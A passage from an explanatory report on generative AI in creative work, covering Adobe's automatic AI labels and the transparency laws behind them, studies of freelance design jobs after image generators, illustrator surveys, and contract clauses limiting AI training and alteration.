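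LinkedIn says it shows an icon on any picture that carries Content Credentials. Brinsa uploaded a Photoshop export that carried the AI record and saw the icon while writing the post but not after publishing it. A picture generated entirely in Firefly kept its icon. That was one person's test, but it suggests that photographers can't predict from the file what their clients' followers will see.

### The laws Adobe cites

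Adobe attributes the automatic labels to new laws, naming the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act. Both laws require the company that supplies the generator to mark content, which is why Adobe says users can't switch the labels off.

California's act requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in generated pictures. The disclosure must include the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. Adobe's record contains nearly the same information. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026. The amendment also requires large online platforms to tell users about such records from January 2027, so labels that few people see today could become much more visible.

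Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to mark generated or manipulated content in a machine-readable way. This duty also began on 2 August 2026, but suppliers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December, as Januschewsky points out.

Under the European rule, suppliers don't have to mark the output of a function that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's material. Removing a spot from a cheek would probably qualify. California's act has no equivalent exception for small edits, although it is debatable whether a repaired photograph was "created" by the generator. Adobe may therefore be labelling more than EU law requires, either because of California or because one rule for all customers is simpler to run.

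The EU also treats an invented scene differently from a repair. A person or business that uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, a realistic picture that would falsely appear authentic, must disclose that it is artificial. A designer has to tell viewers if a picture puts a real politician at a party that never took place, but not if a pimple has been removed.

### One blemish

Suppose a portrait measures 6,000 by 4,000 pixels and the sitter has a spot on her chin that covers 40 by 40. The retoucher needs to replace 1,600 pixels out of 24 million, or one in 15,000. Photoshop and Lightroom offer several ways to do it:

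| Method | Where the new skin comes from | AI label on export? |
|---|---|---|
| Clone stamp, or Lightroom's Heal tool | Other parts of the same photograph | Shouldn't appear, since Adobe exempts traditional tools |
| Remove tool, generative AI off | Calculated without a generative model | Shouldn't appear, for the same reason |
| Remove tool on Auto | Photoshop decides | Probably depends on what Photoshop decides |
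| Generative Fill | A generative model | Yes, as in Brinsa's test |

The results may look identical, so the retoucher can't tell from the picture whether Photoshop will label it. Knowing whether the job ran on Adobe's servers doesn't settle the question either, because a generative model can also run on the user's own machine. According to Fstoppers' *Photoshop's New Blemish Tool Keeps Skin Texture Intact*, Adobe now has a dedicated blemish tool that sorts temporary marks from permanent ones and can highlight every spot it has touched. It is unclear whether that tool triggers the label.

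Nobody seems to have published a test of every tool. According to Barlark's *Adobe Added So Much AI That The New York Times Told Photographers* (2026), a piece of satire written by an AI model, the photography site DIY Photography found that basic blemish retouching in Photoshop 2027 produces the AI tag. The piece doesn't name the tool, so it adds little. A photographer could settle most of the question in an afternoon by removing the same spot with each tool, exporting the results and uploading them to Adobe's Inspect page, which displays the record.

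Adobe could settle it faster by publishing a complete list of the qualifying tools. Januschewsky looked for one and found none, and couldn't establish whether the new Relight function qualifies. The Verge reported that even older options such as automated selection may now count as part of Adobe's AI suite. Adobe says traditional AI features don't trigger the label, but this doesn't help much if photographers can't tell which features those are.

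### A repair and an invention under one label

Adobe's label distinguishes a picture that a model generated entirely from one that it modified. Photographers object mainly to what falls into the second category. Compare four edits to a photograph of a demonstration:

| Edit | Does it change the event? | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Healing a spot on a marcher's face | No | None |
| Replacing the same spot with Generative Fill | No | Modified with generative AI |
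| Adding fifty marchers with Generative Fill | Yes | Modified with generative AI |
| Adding fifty marchers with the clone stamp | Yes | None |

The automatic AI label depends on which tool was used, regardless of whether the picture misleads anyone. In 2006 Reuters withdrew a photograph of Beirut taken after an air strike because a freelancer had thickened the smoke by cloning it by hand. The same edit in Photoshop 2027 shouldn't trigger the label.

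The Verge called the metadata "a blunt way of describing what happened in post-production" and said it could make a paper like the Times lose its readers' trust. Brinsa makes the same complaint about Meta's old wording. A reader who sees "Made with AI" under a news photograph may reasonably conclude that the scene is invented.

There is still a good case for labels. Readers can rarely detect a competent fill by eye, and generating fifty marchers now takes far less skill than cloning them. Labeling generated fills will expose many fakes, even if it misses those of careful forgers and irritates portrait retouchers. A label also gives a picture editor a reason to ask questions before publication. The Times has long supported this kind of record. It was a founding member of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the industry group behind Content Credentials, and in 2021 its research team built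 a prototype that traced a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication. PetaPixel reported that the paper's support has not changed.

A missing automatic label is poor evidence that a picture is the artist's own work, though some photographers and illustrators hope labels will help them prove this. The label could also be missing because someone took a screenshot, used a program that writes no record, or finished the picture before August 2026. An illustrator can better show how she made a drawing by switching on the optional Content Credentials and keeping her layered files. The automatic label matters more when it is present, for instance if an artist has left a generated background out of a copyright application.

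One remedy would be a more detailed label. Photoshop has the user's selection, so it could record that a fill covered 0.007 per cent of the portrait, or 68 per cent of the olive oil banner. But the size of a fill can mislead. A gun added to a protester's hand might cover 20,000 pixels, less than 0.1 per cent of the photograph, and it would change the entire story. A small copy of the picture before the edit would be more useful to an editor. The C2PA standard allows such thumbnails, but photographers might not want clients to see every unretouched face.

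### Who pays when a client rejects the file

The photographer usually pays when a client rejects pictures. For example, a freelancer might deliver 40 staff portraits to a company that doesn't accept AI-generated pictures, and the company might find the label and send them all back. Redoing the retouching from the original camera files at ten minutes a portrait would take nearly seven hours. At $50 an hour, that is about $330 of unpaid work, and the freelancer may lose the whole fee if the company can't wait. A staff photographer would do the same work on the employer's time.

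The freelancer is unlikely to recover the money. Adobe's indemnity, where a customer has one, covers claims that the output infringes someone's rights, not this kind of loss. Adobe's labelling FAQ refers people with an unexpected label to the platform that displays it, but the platform can point to the record in the file.

Brinsa reports a case from November in which a professional photographer complained on Adobe's forum that his clients' photographs now carried an AI label on Instagram, even though he had worked from the original camera files. Photoshop 2026 had displayed a message on export about the use of an AI-generated image. He may have placed a generated element in the document without realising it, or Photoshop may have been wrong. Either way, he had to find the cause himself while his clients' followers could see the label.

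The easiest protection is to check files before delivery. Adobe's Inspect page does this. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* recommends a browser tool that also tests whether anyone has changed the file since it was signed. A photographer who finds a label can repeat the edit with the Heal tool, as the Lightroom moderator suggested for small repairs. This adds work for news photographers filing from the street on deadline.

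Januschewsky considers a labelled press photograph worthless to an editor, however small the repair. That seems slightly too strong, because an editor who has the camera file can compare it with the edited version in a minute or two. But the label would stay in the published file unless the paper removed it, and a paper that helped found the labelling system would find the removal hard to explain.

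### The call for an off switch

Photographers were asking Adobe for a way to avoid generative AI before the Times acted. Palmer (2025), a visual journalist and teacher, asked the company for an AI-free Photoshop to help journalists record the world honestly. Two days after the news about the Times broke, Foley (2026) discussed a switch to turn off generative AI as a way for Adobe to recover trust, and wondered whether the company would provide one.

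Adobe had earlier rejected the similar idea of offering versions of its programs without AI for artists who oppose the technology, and one of its executives said customers needed to "embrace" AI, according to Shibu in *Adobe Says Creators 'Need to Embrace' AI*. Users can hide the AI Assisted Editor button in Photoshop's preferences, but Brinsa points out that this does not change how any tool in the normal editor works.

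A switch to turn off generative tools looks technically easy to add. Photoshop must already detect each use of a tool that triggers the label, so it could presumably block the tool at that point, or at least warn the user before the edit instead of at export. The Remove tool already has a mode without generative AI. The transparency laws don't prevent Adobe from adding a switch either, since they require companies to mark generated content and a switch would stop users from making any.

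Adobe has commercial reasons to hesitate over adding a prominent switch for generative functions. They are the main selling point of each new version, and the switch would encourage people to turn them off. Adobe could reduce that effect by leaving the functions on by default, which would still satisfy most newspaper photographers. The Times could then replace its rule about version numbers with a rule about that one setting, which a photographer could also check in five seconds.

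A switch would be less useful to designers who want generative fill for some jobs and unlabeled files for others. They would have to remember to change the setting between jobs, and pictures from other people could still carry labels. These designers need a published list of the tools that trigger the label and a warning before each one runs.

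## Freelance job platforms after image generators arrived

Many illustrators and designers worry that clients will stop hiring them because a generator can make the picture. Online job platforms provide some of the earliest evidence of whether this is happening, because they record each job and their clients hire for short tasks and can change their habits within weeks.

Two studies of the first year after image generators came out found that design work declined, though their estimates of the decline differ. Figures up to 2026 are more mixed, with illustration shrinking relative to other kinds of work, graphic design roughly steady, and video growing.

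### How researchers isolate an effect

Economists estimate the effect of image generators on freelance design jobs with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in the number of design jobs after a release, then subtract the change in freelance work that the generators hardly affect. The second change is an estimate of what would have happened to design jobs without the generators. Comparing only design jobs before and after the release would be misleading, because other kinds of freelance work were declining at the same time.

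Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, applied this method to 1.39 million job posts from a large freelancing platform that they don't name. The posts date from July 2021 to July 2023. The dividing line is 20 July 2022, their date for the first public release of an image generator. Their comparison group is data entry, video services and audio services, which they describe as manual-intensive. The table gives the average logarithm of the number of posts per country and week:

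| Type of work | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 |
| Video services | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 |
| Audio services | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 |

The logarithm of the number of posts fell by 0.15 on average in the three comparison categories, so it fell by an extra 0.21 in graphic design, which means about 19 per cent fewer posts. The same calculation gives about 16 per cent for 3D modelling, and the study's headline figure for all image work is 17 per cent.

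The method assumes that design and the comparison group would have moved in parallel without the generators. Demirci and colleagues checked that the two had done so before July 2022, and they found no significant effect when they tested a false release date. Three other statistical methods gave declines of 10 to 16 per cent.

The size of the effect is less certain than these checks suggest. Graphic design rose from 22.15 to 24.29 per cent of all posts in the sample, while the comparison categories together rose from 12.18 to 13.51 per cent. Across the whole platform, design posts therefore fell by only about 1 per cent relative to the comparison group. The regression gives a country with a handful of posts as much weight as one with hundreds, and the small audio category as much weight as data entry, so the 17 per cent estimate seems to describe a typical country rather than the platform's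 total.

### Fewer jobs, even for the best rated

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered design, image editing and art with people in less affected occupations, such as data entry and administrative services. After OpenAI announced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, the design, image editing and art freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1 per cent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent relative to the comparison group.

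Those percentages probably understate the loss of jobs. The average freelancer started a job once every two to three months, so most monthly counts are zero. To handle the zeros, the researchers used a scale that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but not for zeros and ones. For someone who averages 0.4 jobs a month, a fall of 0.021 on that scale is about 0.02 jobs, or roughly 5 per cent.

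Hui and colleagues found that none of the measures of a freelancer's record they examined softened the decline, including past jobs, past earnings, success rates, hourly rates and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Designers who had earned more in the past lost more, although many of the other differences were not statistically significant. One explanation is that generators help weaker freelancers more, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a strong one. Hui and colleagues also found that the best freelancers did not lower their prices much.

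Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that the declines were still growing six to eight months after the releases. Image generators struggled with hands and lettering at the time, so these results cover only their early effects.

Not every early study found a decline. In an appendix, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) estimated that text-to-image models had small effects on image-related work at another labour platform, some positive and some negative. The paper attributes this to the models not yet being powerful enough to affect a wide range of jobs.

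### What can distort the comparison

Clients can move from the affected group to the comparison group, which counts the same change twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. If a platform has 100 design posts and 100 video posts a month, and ten clients switch from a poster to a short video, the figures become 90 and 110. Design has then fallen by 18 per cent relative to video, although only ten jobs moved and no generator was involved. This is a concern for the study by Demirci and colleagues, because video was part of their comparison group and its share of posts grew by about a quarter.

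Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026) found in *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* that, after ChatGPT came out, freelancers on a large platform whose skills were more exposed to it moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. Hui and colleagues could miss such moves because they recorded each profile only once, in April 2023. A designer who had relabelled herself as a video editor by then would count as a video editor throughout, and any work she had lost as a designer would make the comparison group look worse.

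The same snapshot leaves out people who had closed their accounts. If they had lost the most, the true decline was larger. Their absence may also help explain why the two studies differ. If 100 designers share 100 jobs, the number of jobs falls to 83, and 15 designers close their accounts, the remaining 85 have lost only about 2 per cent of their jobs on average, while the market has lost 17 per cent.

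Job posts are also an imperfect measure. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire, so a lost post does not always mean a lost job. Platform records also don't show whether a client who stopped posting had turned to a generator, hired an employee or gone out of business. The Upwork study had only the first few months of 2022 to show that designers and others were on similar paths before the release. The researchers partly made up for this by comparing designers with themselves a year earlier, which gave similar results.

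### Pictures made before anyone orders them

Job posts don't capture the money many illustrators earn from work they publish first and sell afterwards. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art where artists attract followers and sell them subscriptions. They examined the effect of the launch of the NovelAI image generator in October 2022.

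The comparison group was comic artists. A comic character needs to look the same in every panel, which was difficult to achieve because the generator's results were random, whereas an illustration stands alone. A month after the launch, AI pictures made up about 22 per cent of new illustration posts but only 4 per cent of comics.

Uploads by illustrators who didn't use AI fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those of the comic artists, and by 14.3 per cent among illustrators who linked to a page where they sold something. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Uploads and bookmarks fell more for artists who drew characters from series that attracted many AI pictures, which is good evidence that competition, and not just discouragement, contributed to the declines. Some illustrators responded by drawing characters from more series. The study measures uploads and attention, though,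 and an artist could upload less and still earn as much from commissions.

Stock libraries are closer to the work of a commercial illustrator. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examined a large stock-image marketplace that began admitting AI pictures in December 2022 if sellers labelled them. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) explains that the marketplace kept its ban in some markets, which served as the comparison. Generated pictures crowded out others, which matches the complaint from Adobe Stock contributors that AI pictures compete with their own, but buyers got more variety and better quality.

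### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The most recent platform figures come from Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork. It compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. The last column converts the report's changes in share into relative changes:

| Category on Upwork | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
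|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 | −12% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 1.34% | +0.04 | +3% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |

Graphic design and illustration lost the same number of points, but illustration is a much smaller category, so it lost about a ninth of its share in a year. Illustration accounts for 5.9 per cent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but 1.1 per cent of Upwork posts, while graphic design accounts for 2.3 per cent of conversations and more than 10 per cent of posts. A client may be happy with a generated drawing for a blog but still want a person to deliver a finished brochure with the right logo and print settings.

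Chin and colleagues found the same tendency across Upwork between 2023 and 2025. Categories where people used ChatGPT more intensively tended to lose share, and 43 of 63 categories fitted this pattern. The other 20 did not, so direct use of AI explains only part of the changes. A category can also lose share while its number of jobs grows. The report has no comparison group that would show what caused the changes, and both companies behind it have an interest in showing that AI and freelancing are compatible.

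The report also found that clients who asked for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output offered fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other clients in the same category and month. Their hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers on their hourly contracts worked 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. Chin and colleagues compare this to the rebound effect in energy use, where a more efficient engine can lead people to drive more. However, clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to mention AI, and these figures cover all kinds of work, from chatbots to video.

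Ratings seem to matter less than they used to. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) measured how well freelancers' profiles predict how much work they get, using 2.26 million Upwork contracts held by 49,610 freelancers between 2021 and March 2026. In the categories most exposed to AI, the predictive importance of skills, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8 per cent relative to unexposed categories, and the importance of price rose by about 1.1 per cent. Work also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and the effects were largest at the end of the period.

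This supports the earlier finding that top-rated designers were not protected, but the exposure scores measure exposure to language models. They may therefore rank an illustrator as less exposed than a copywriter even where image generators threaten the illustrator more. The sample also includes only people whose profiles were still visible in March 2026.

There is less evidence of harm outside the platforms. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, used US government statistics for 2017 to 2024 and found little sign that earnings fell in the artistic occupations most exposed to language models. Some of his estimates were slightly positive. In some versions of the analysis, employment grew more slowly in 2023 for the more exposed occupations. The exposure measure has the same weakness here, and "artists" covers far more people than illustrators.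 Even so, employees and established professionals may well have lost less than people who sell small jobs on a platform.

### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

Many of the people who do those small jobs live in countries where a few dollars buy more. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Of the eleven who worked in design and media, ten used generative AI in their work and seven said it was replacing freelance work.

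In the whole group, 21 people used the tools, 16 said AI was replacing work, and 13 did both. Most of the 16 thought other people would lose work, such as beginners, people who don't update their skills or people in another field. One web developer thought graphic designers were in trouble but web work was safe.

The interviews show how prices can fall even when clients don't use AI. A freelancer who does marketing and search optimisation said that clients offer less for a design and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." Another participant said freelancers had an informal rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but logos now sell for one to three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and then template services such as Canva and AI. He had left graphic design for academic writing, and moves like his make the platform studies harder to interpret.

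Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which freelancers adopt the tools to keep up, but competitors and clients have them too, so the time saved leads to lower prices. This is plausible, but Hasan calls it a proposition to test. Only three participants described price pressure directly, none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and 25 of the 30 were students. Experienced art directors in richer countries might describe a different market.

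### When a four-hour job takes one hour

Whether faster work leads to less work depends on how many more pictures clients order when prices fall, which economists call the elasticity of demand, or e. If e is 1, a 1 per cent price cut increases orders by about 1 per cent.

Suppose that clients in some market order 100 banners a month. Each takes four hours, and designers charge $50 an hour, so a banner costs $200. Generative tools then cut the work to one hour, and the price follows the time down to $50. The price is now a quarter of what it was, so the number of orders grows by a factor of 4^e. Each order takes a quarter of the time, so total hours change by:

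4^e × 1/4 = (1/4)^(1 − e)

| Elasticity e | Banners ordered | Hours of work | Designers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 400 | $20,000 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | $10,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | 800 | 800 | $40,000 |

A shop that needs one banner for its summer sale will not order four just because banners are cheaper, so its e is low. An advertiser who tests twenty versions of an advert to see which sells best may have an e well above 1. None of these studies has estimated e for design work, so it is unclear which row is closest to the truth.

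The calculation leaves out unpaid time. If each order also takes half an hour of emails, the designers in the third row go from 50 unpaid hours a month to 200. They earn the same $20,000 but work 600 hours instead of 450, so their hourly income falls from $44 to $33.

It also assumes that clients still hire someone. At an elasticity of 1.5, clients want 800 banners, but if they make more than half of these themselves, designers end up with fewer than the 400 hours they started with. In the table, cheaper banners always bring more orders, so a fall in job posts on the platforms after the generators arrived can't come from faster designers charging less. If the fall is real, the more likely cause is that some clients stopped posting jobs and made the pictures themselves.

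### Hourly and fixed fees

The way a designer charges determines who benefits first when a job gets faster. The table shows the same banner, which used to take four hours and cost $200, after the work has fallen to one hour:

| Arrangement | Client pays | Designer earns per hour | Who keeps the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate stays at $50 | $50 | $50 | Client |
| Fixed fee stays at $200 | $200 | $200 | Designer |
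| Fixed fee drops to $100 | $100 | $100 | Both |
| Hourly rate rises to $100 | $100 | $100 | Both |

A designer on an hourly rate has to find three more hours of work to earn what she did before. On a fixed fee she can keep the whole gain, but if the generative fill keeps failing and the job still takes six hours, she earns $33 an hour.

In the Upwork sample that Siddiq and Zhang used, 61 per cent of contracts had a fixed price and 39 per cent were hourly. If designers resemble the rest of the platform, most of their contracts have a fixed price, which lets them keep the saving until a client asks for a lower price or a competitor offers one. The logo prices in Bangladesh suggest that this can happen quickly for simple work. Established clients who value reliability will probably take longer to renegotiate.

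There is little sign that clients pay faster designers a higher hourly rate. Chin and colleagues found almost no difference in hourly rates between AI-related posts and others. Clients spent more on the AI-related posts because they bought more hours or bigger projects. A designer who has become faster may do better selling a larger package, such as a banner in twelve formats for a fixed price, than asking for $100 an hour.

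### Image generators in general or Generative Fill

The studies of design work above measure the effect of image generators in general, and none isolates the tools built into design software. Adobe released Generative Fill as a public beta in May 2023, a month after Hui and colleagues' data end and about two months before Demirci and colleagues' data end. The early declines therefore happened almost entirely without Generative Fill. The figures for 2025 and 2026 cover a period when designers used it widely, but they don't separate its effect from those of ChatGPT, Midjourney, Canva and other influences.

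The closest evidence comes from Adobe, which sells the tool. *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that 57.6 per cent of photo professionals surveyed in the US make substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting background elements, and half use it to combine images. These are typical jobs for Generative Fill and the Remove tool, but the figures cover generative AI in any program and don't measure its effect on income.

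Adobe also reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8 per cent between September 2025 and April 2026, from roughly 10,500 to 11,300. The first figure came from postings on Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second from the data company Revelio Labs, because Indeed had changed its policy. The change of source could easily account for the difference of 800 postings. Even if the increase is real, it doesn't show that Adobe's tools caused it.

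Built-in tools could well have a different effect from standalone generators. Midjourney lets clients who can't draw make images without hiring an illustrator. Generative Fill has mostly helped people who already knew Photoshop and had a photograph to edit work faster, so more of the early gain may have gone to designers. That advantage would shrink as Photoshop's AI Assistant makes the program easier for clients to use.

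Researchers could test this with platforms' existing data. Job posts often name the software they require, so a study could compare Photoshop jobs that generative fill speeds up, such as removing objects and extending backgrounds, with those it doesn't, such as preparing files for print. Both kinds already faced competition from standalone generators before generative fill arrived in May 2023, though not necessarily to the same degree. If posts or fees for the first kind fell relative to the second soon afterward, generative fill would be the most likely cause. Adobe could run a cleaner experiment by giving its next generative feature to a random half of its subscribers first and asking both halves what they charged.

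## What illustrators report and what their contracts now say

Job platforms record little of the work that illustrators do for publishers, magazines and advertising agencies, which mostly hire them directly or through an agent. The main evidence on that work comes from surveys by illustrators' organisations. The share of respondents who say they have lost work to AI has risen quickly, though the exact level is uncertain because illustrators choose whether to take part. Illustrators and their agents have also begun to ask clients for contract terms that limit AI training and the use of AI to alter finished pictures.

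### Lost commissions

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, asked its 12,500 members about AI and received 787 answers, only some of them from illustrators. Of the illustrators, 26 per cent had already lost work to generative AI, and 5 per cent had used it because a client asked them to, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). The book website Literary Hub reported that 37 per cent of them had seen the income from their work fall.

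The newest British figures come from the Association of Illustrators (AOI), a professional body. In its 2026 survey, 46 per cent of 549 illustrators said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* quotes the AOI's finding that AI also affects how clients structure and value commissions. The fullest account is in a Beijing newspaper, 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026):

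| What happened to the illustrator | Share |
|---|---|
| A client's brief or mood board contained AI-generated images | 62% |
| Lost work to generative AI | 46% |
| A client asked them to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated image | 36% |
| Pressure to accept a lower fee | 31% |
| A client asked for faster delivery | 27% |

More than half also said their illustration income had fallen in the past 12 months, and 22 per cent of those had lost over half of it. Comics artists lost work too, and some clients hired them to redraw or refine generated pictures, according to Corrêa de Brito's *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (2026).

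The 46 per cent includes everyone who has ever lost a commission this way, so it can keep rising even if clients switch to AI more slowly. If the 2025 and 2026 surveys reached similar people, about a fifth of those who had lost nothing by 2025 (14 of 68 percentage points) lost their first commission to AI within a year.

In a count of illustrators who have lost work, losing one small magazine drawing counts as much as losing a year of packaging work. The AOI therefore asked those who knew they had lost work, and could estimate how much, what they had lost over 12 months. More than half said £2,500 or more, and nearly a quarter said £10,000 or more. Those who lost £10,000 or more would be only about 11 per cent of all respondents, even if everyone who had lost work could give an estimate.

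Surveys of other groups give roughly similar levels. Azernews, an Azerbaijani news site, reported on a survey by the Swedish Illustrators' Association, and PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers one by Britain's Association of Photographers. The design magazine Creative Boom surveyed 380 illustrators for *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (Cowan, 2026), and the design company ZURB summarised their answers about AI.

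| Survey | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish Illustrators' Association | Not stated | 42% lost jobs or income to AI, against 30% two years earlier |
| Association of Photographers | About 600 | 58% lost work to generative AI |
| Creative Boom | 380 | About 60% said AI affected their work or income in the past year |

Only a third of the affected illustrators in Creative Boom's survey, about 20 per cent of the whole sample, called the effect significant.

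### Who answers, and who doesn't

People who have lost work to AI had more reason to answer the Association of Illustrators (AOI) survey. In its call for responses, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the AOI invited answers from people AI had not affected at all. But it also said it would use the data for campaigning and in talks with the government, and it asked readers to share the survey. People who think concerns about AI are exaggerated would probably have ignored it.

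The photographers' survey shows how much this could matter. About 600 of 3,000 members answered, and 58 per cent of those, or 348 people, said they had lost work. If no other member lost work, the true share is 12 per cent, and if every other member did, it is 92 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. Pooling surveys doesn't remove the problem either. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a joint report by the AOI and four other organisations with evidence from more than 10,000 creators, but they were also volunteers.

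The mix of respondents can also change from year to year, which affects the totals. In the AOI survey, 60 per cent of illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, against 36 per cent of the others. The total was 46 per cent, so the first group must have made up about 42 per cent of respondents. If it had made up only 20 per cent, the total would have been about 41 per cent, even with the same rate of lost work in each group.

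Illustrators may also blame AI for commissions they lost for other reasons, since clients who stop calling rarely explain why. The AOI cautions that a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets are hurting illustrators too.

Other errors make the surveys understate the damage. Someone who gave up illustration last year has probably left the association and won't see the survey. Illustrators also can't report commissions they were never offered because the client used a generator instead.

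The photographers who reported those lost jobs also reported a 10 per cent rise in income over the year. Those still working may have done fewer, better-paid jobs, or the most successful members may have been more likely to answer. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reported a similar split in a 2025 survey of about 1,500 illustrators, with median earnings rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK and shrinking for part-timers. We would expect this pattern if AI mainly replaces small jobs, but the survey didn't establish the cause.

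### Official figures

Governments choose the people they survey, which avoids much of this bias, but their figures describe illustrators poorly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics groups illustrators with painters and sculptors, and its main wage survey leaves out the self-employed. Britain's main earnings survey also covers only employees, so neither survey would show a fall in freelance illustrators' commissions.

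Graphic designers are more likely than illustrators to have an employer, so official figures describe them better. The Bureau put their median wage at $61,300 in May 2024 and expected the number of jobs to grow slowly, by about 2 per cent over ten years. That projection could easily be wrong because the technology is changing so fast.

Makridis found little sign in US government data up to 2024 that artists' earnings had fallen. Semafor reports a related analysis of Gallup polls, in which the artists most exposed to AI worked slightly more hours in 2024 than in 2022. Hours are a weak measure of how well artists are doing, since an illustrator who earns less per picture may work longer to make up for it. The data also end before the AOI's 2025 and 2026 surveys, so they can't contradict the recent rise.

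The official figures and the surveys are therefore compatible. Salaried designers may have lost little so far while freelance illustrators lost a good deal.

### What the clauses cover

In the AOI survey, 98 per cent of illustrators want AI companies to get permission before training on copyrighted pictures. An individual illustrator can't get an AI company to do this, but she can ask her own clients to. In the US, freelancers generally can't negotiate fees as a group, because competition law treats each of them as a separate business. Their organisations and agents therefore publish clauses and guidelines, but clients still have to agree to each contract.

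| Issue | Who proposes it | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Jacky Winter, an illustration agency | The client may not train AI on delivered work unless the usage terms allow it |
| Changes to the picture | Jacky Winter | No changes with AI tools without written permission |
| Imitation | ITSme Society, a group of agencies | The illustrator must consent before a client uses tools that can generate work in the same style or genre |
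| Disclosure | Graphic Artists Guild, a US body | Tell clients about generative AI in any part of the process |
| AI on book covers | Authors Guild, a US writers' body | The publisher needs the author's approval for AI-generated artwork |
| Fees | Authors Guild | The author gets 80 to 90 per cent of income from licensing a book for training |

ITSme's agencies announced their clause in July 2023, according to ITSme Society's *Preventing an AI Generated Visual Future* (2023). Jacky Winter added its training clause in late 2024, decided by August 2025 that the clause was not enough, and later published a wider policy. Jacky Winter's *Dear Jacky* (2025) explains that some clients had fed artists' pictures into AI tools to make images for a brief, sometimes before the artist had accepted the job. Others had used AI to animate or reformat finished work, and the agency found out when the campaign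 went live.

A ban on training doesn't cover all of this. A client who uploads a picture as a reference for one new image usually leaves the model unchanged, so the client can correctly say that no training took place. Generating a new picture from an old one isn't quite a change to the old one either. ITSme's wording would cover both, but it is very broad, because almost any image generator can imitate almost any style. A client who followed it literally might have to stop using Photoshop's generative tools on that illustrator's work. A clause that separately names training, AI alterations and use as a reference picture would be easier to follow.

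Illustrators also use these tools, and their organisations disagree on how much to tell clients. The Graphic Artists Guild's *Generative AI Ethical Use Guidelines* call for disclosure of any use. Jacky Winter promises that final artwork is human-made unless it states otherwise, but lets its artists use AI while making the work and requires them to explain that use if a client asks. One use it says it had to consider is extending the background of an artwork.

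Practice is looser than either rule. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells design assets. More than half said they don't tell clients about their AI use, and only one in four had gained financially from it. An illustrator who hides her own use is in a weak position to demand disclosure from a publisher. Some clients also ban AI outright, so staying silent could put her in breach of contract.

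The fee terms are the least developed part. The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* suggest that the writer receive 80 to 90 per cent of the fee for an AI training licence, because the publisher acts mainly as an agent in such a deal. The illustrator of the book's cover would receive nothing under that clause, which covers only the writer's work. She could ask for a similar share if a publisher licensed its covers, but she would have to negotiate it herself.

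### One book cover

Suppose an English illustrator paints a lighthouse for the cover of a novel. She charges £1,200 and licenses the picture for the front of the UK paperback for five years. She uses a version of the Association of Illustrators' *Illustrator Commissioner Agreement* that illustrators were sharing before image generators became common. It doesn't mention AI, but several of its general terms apply.

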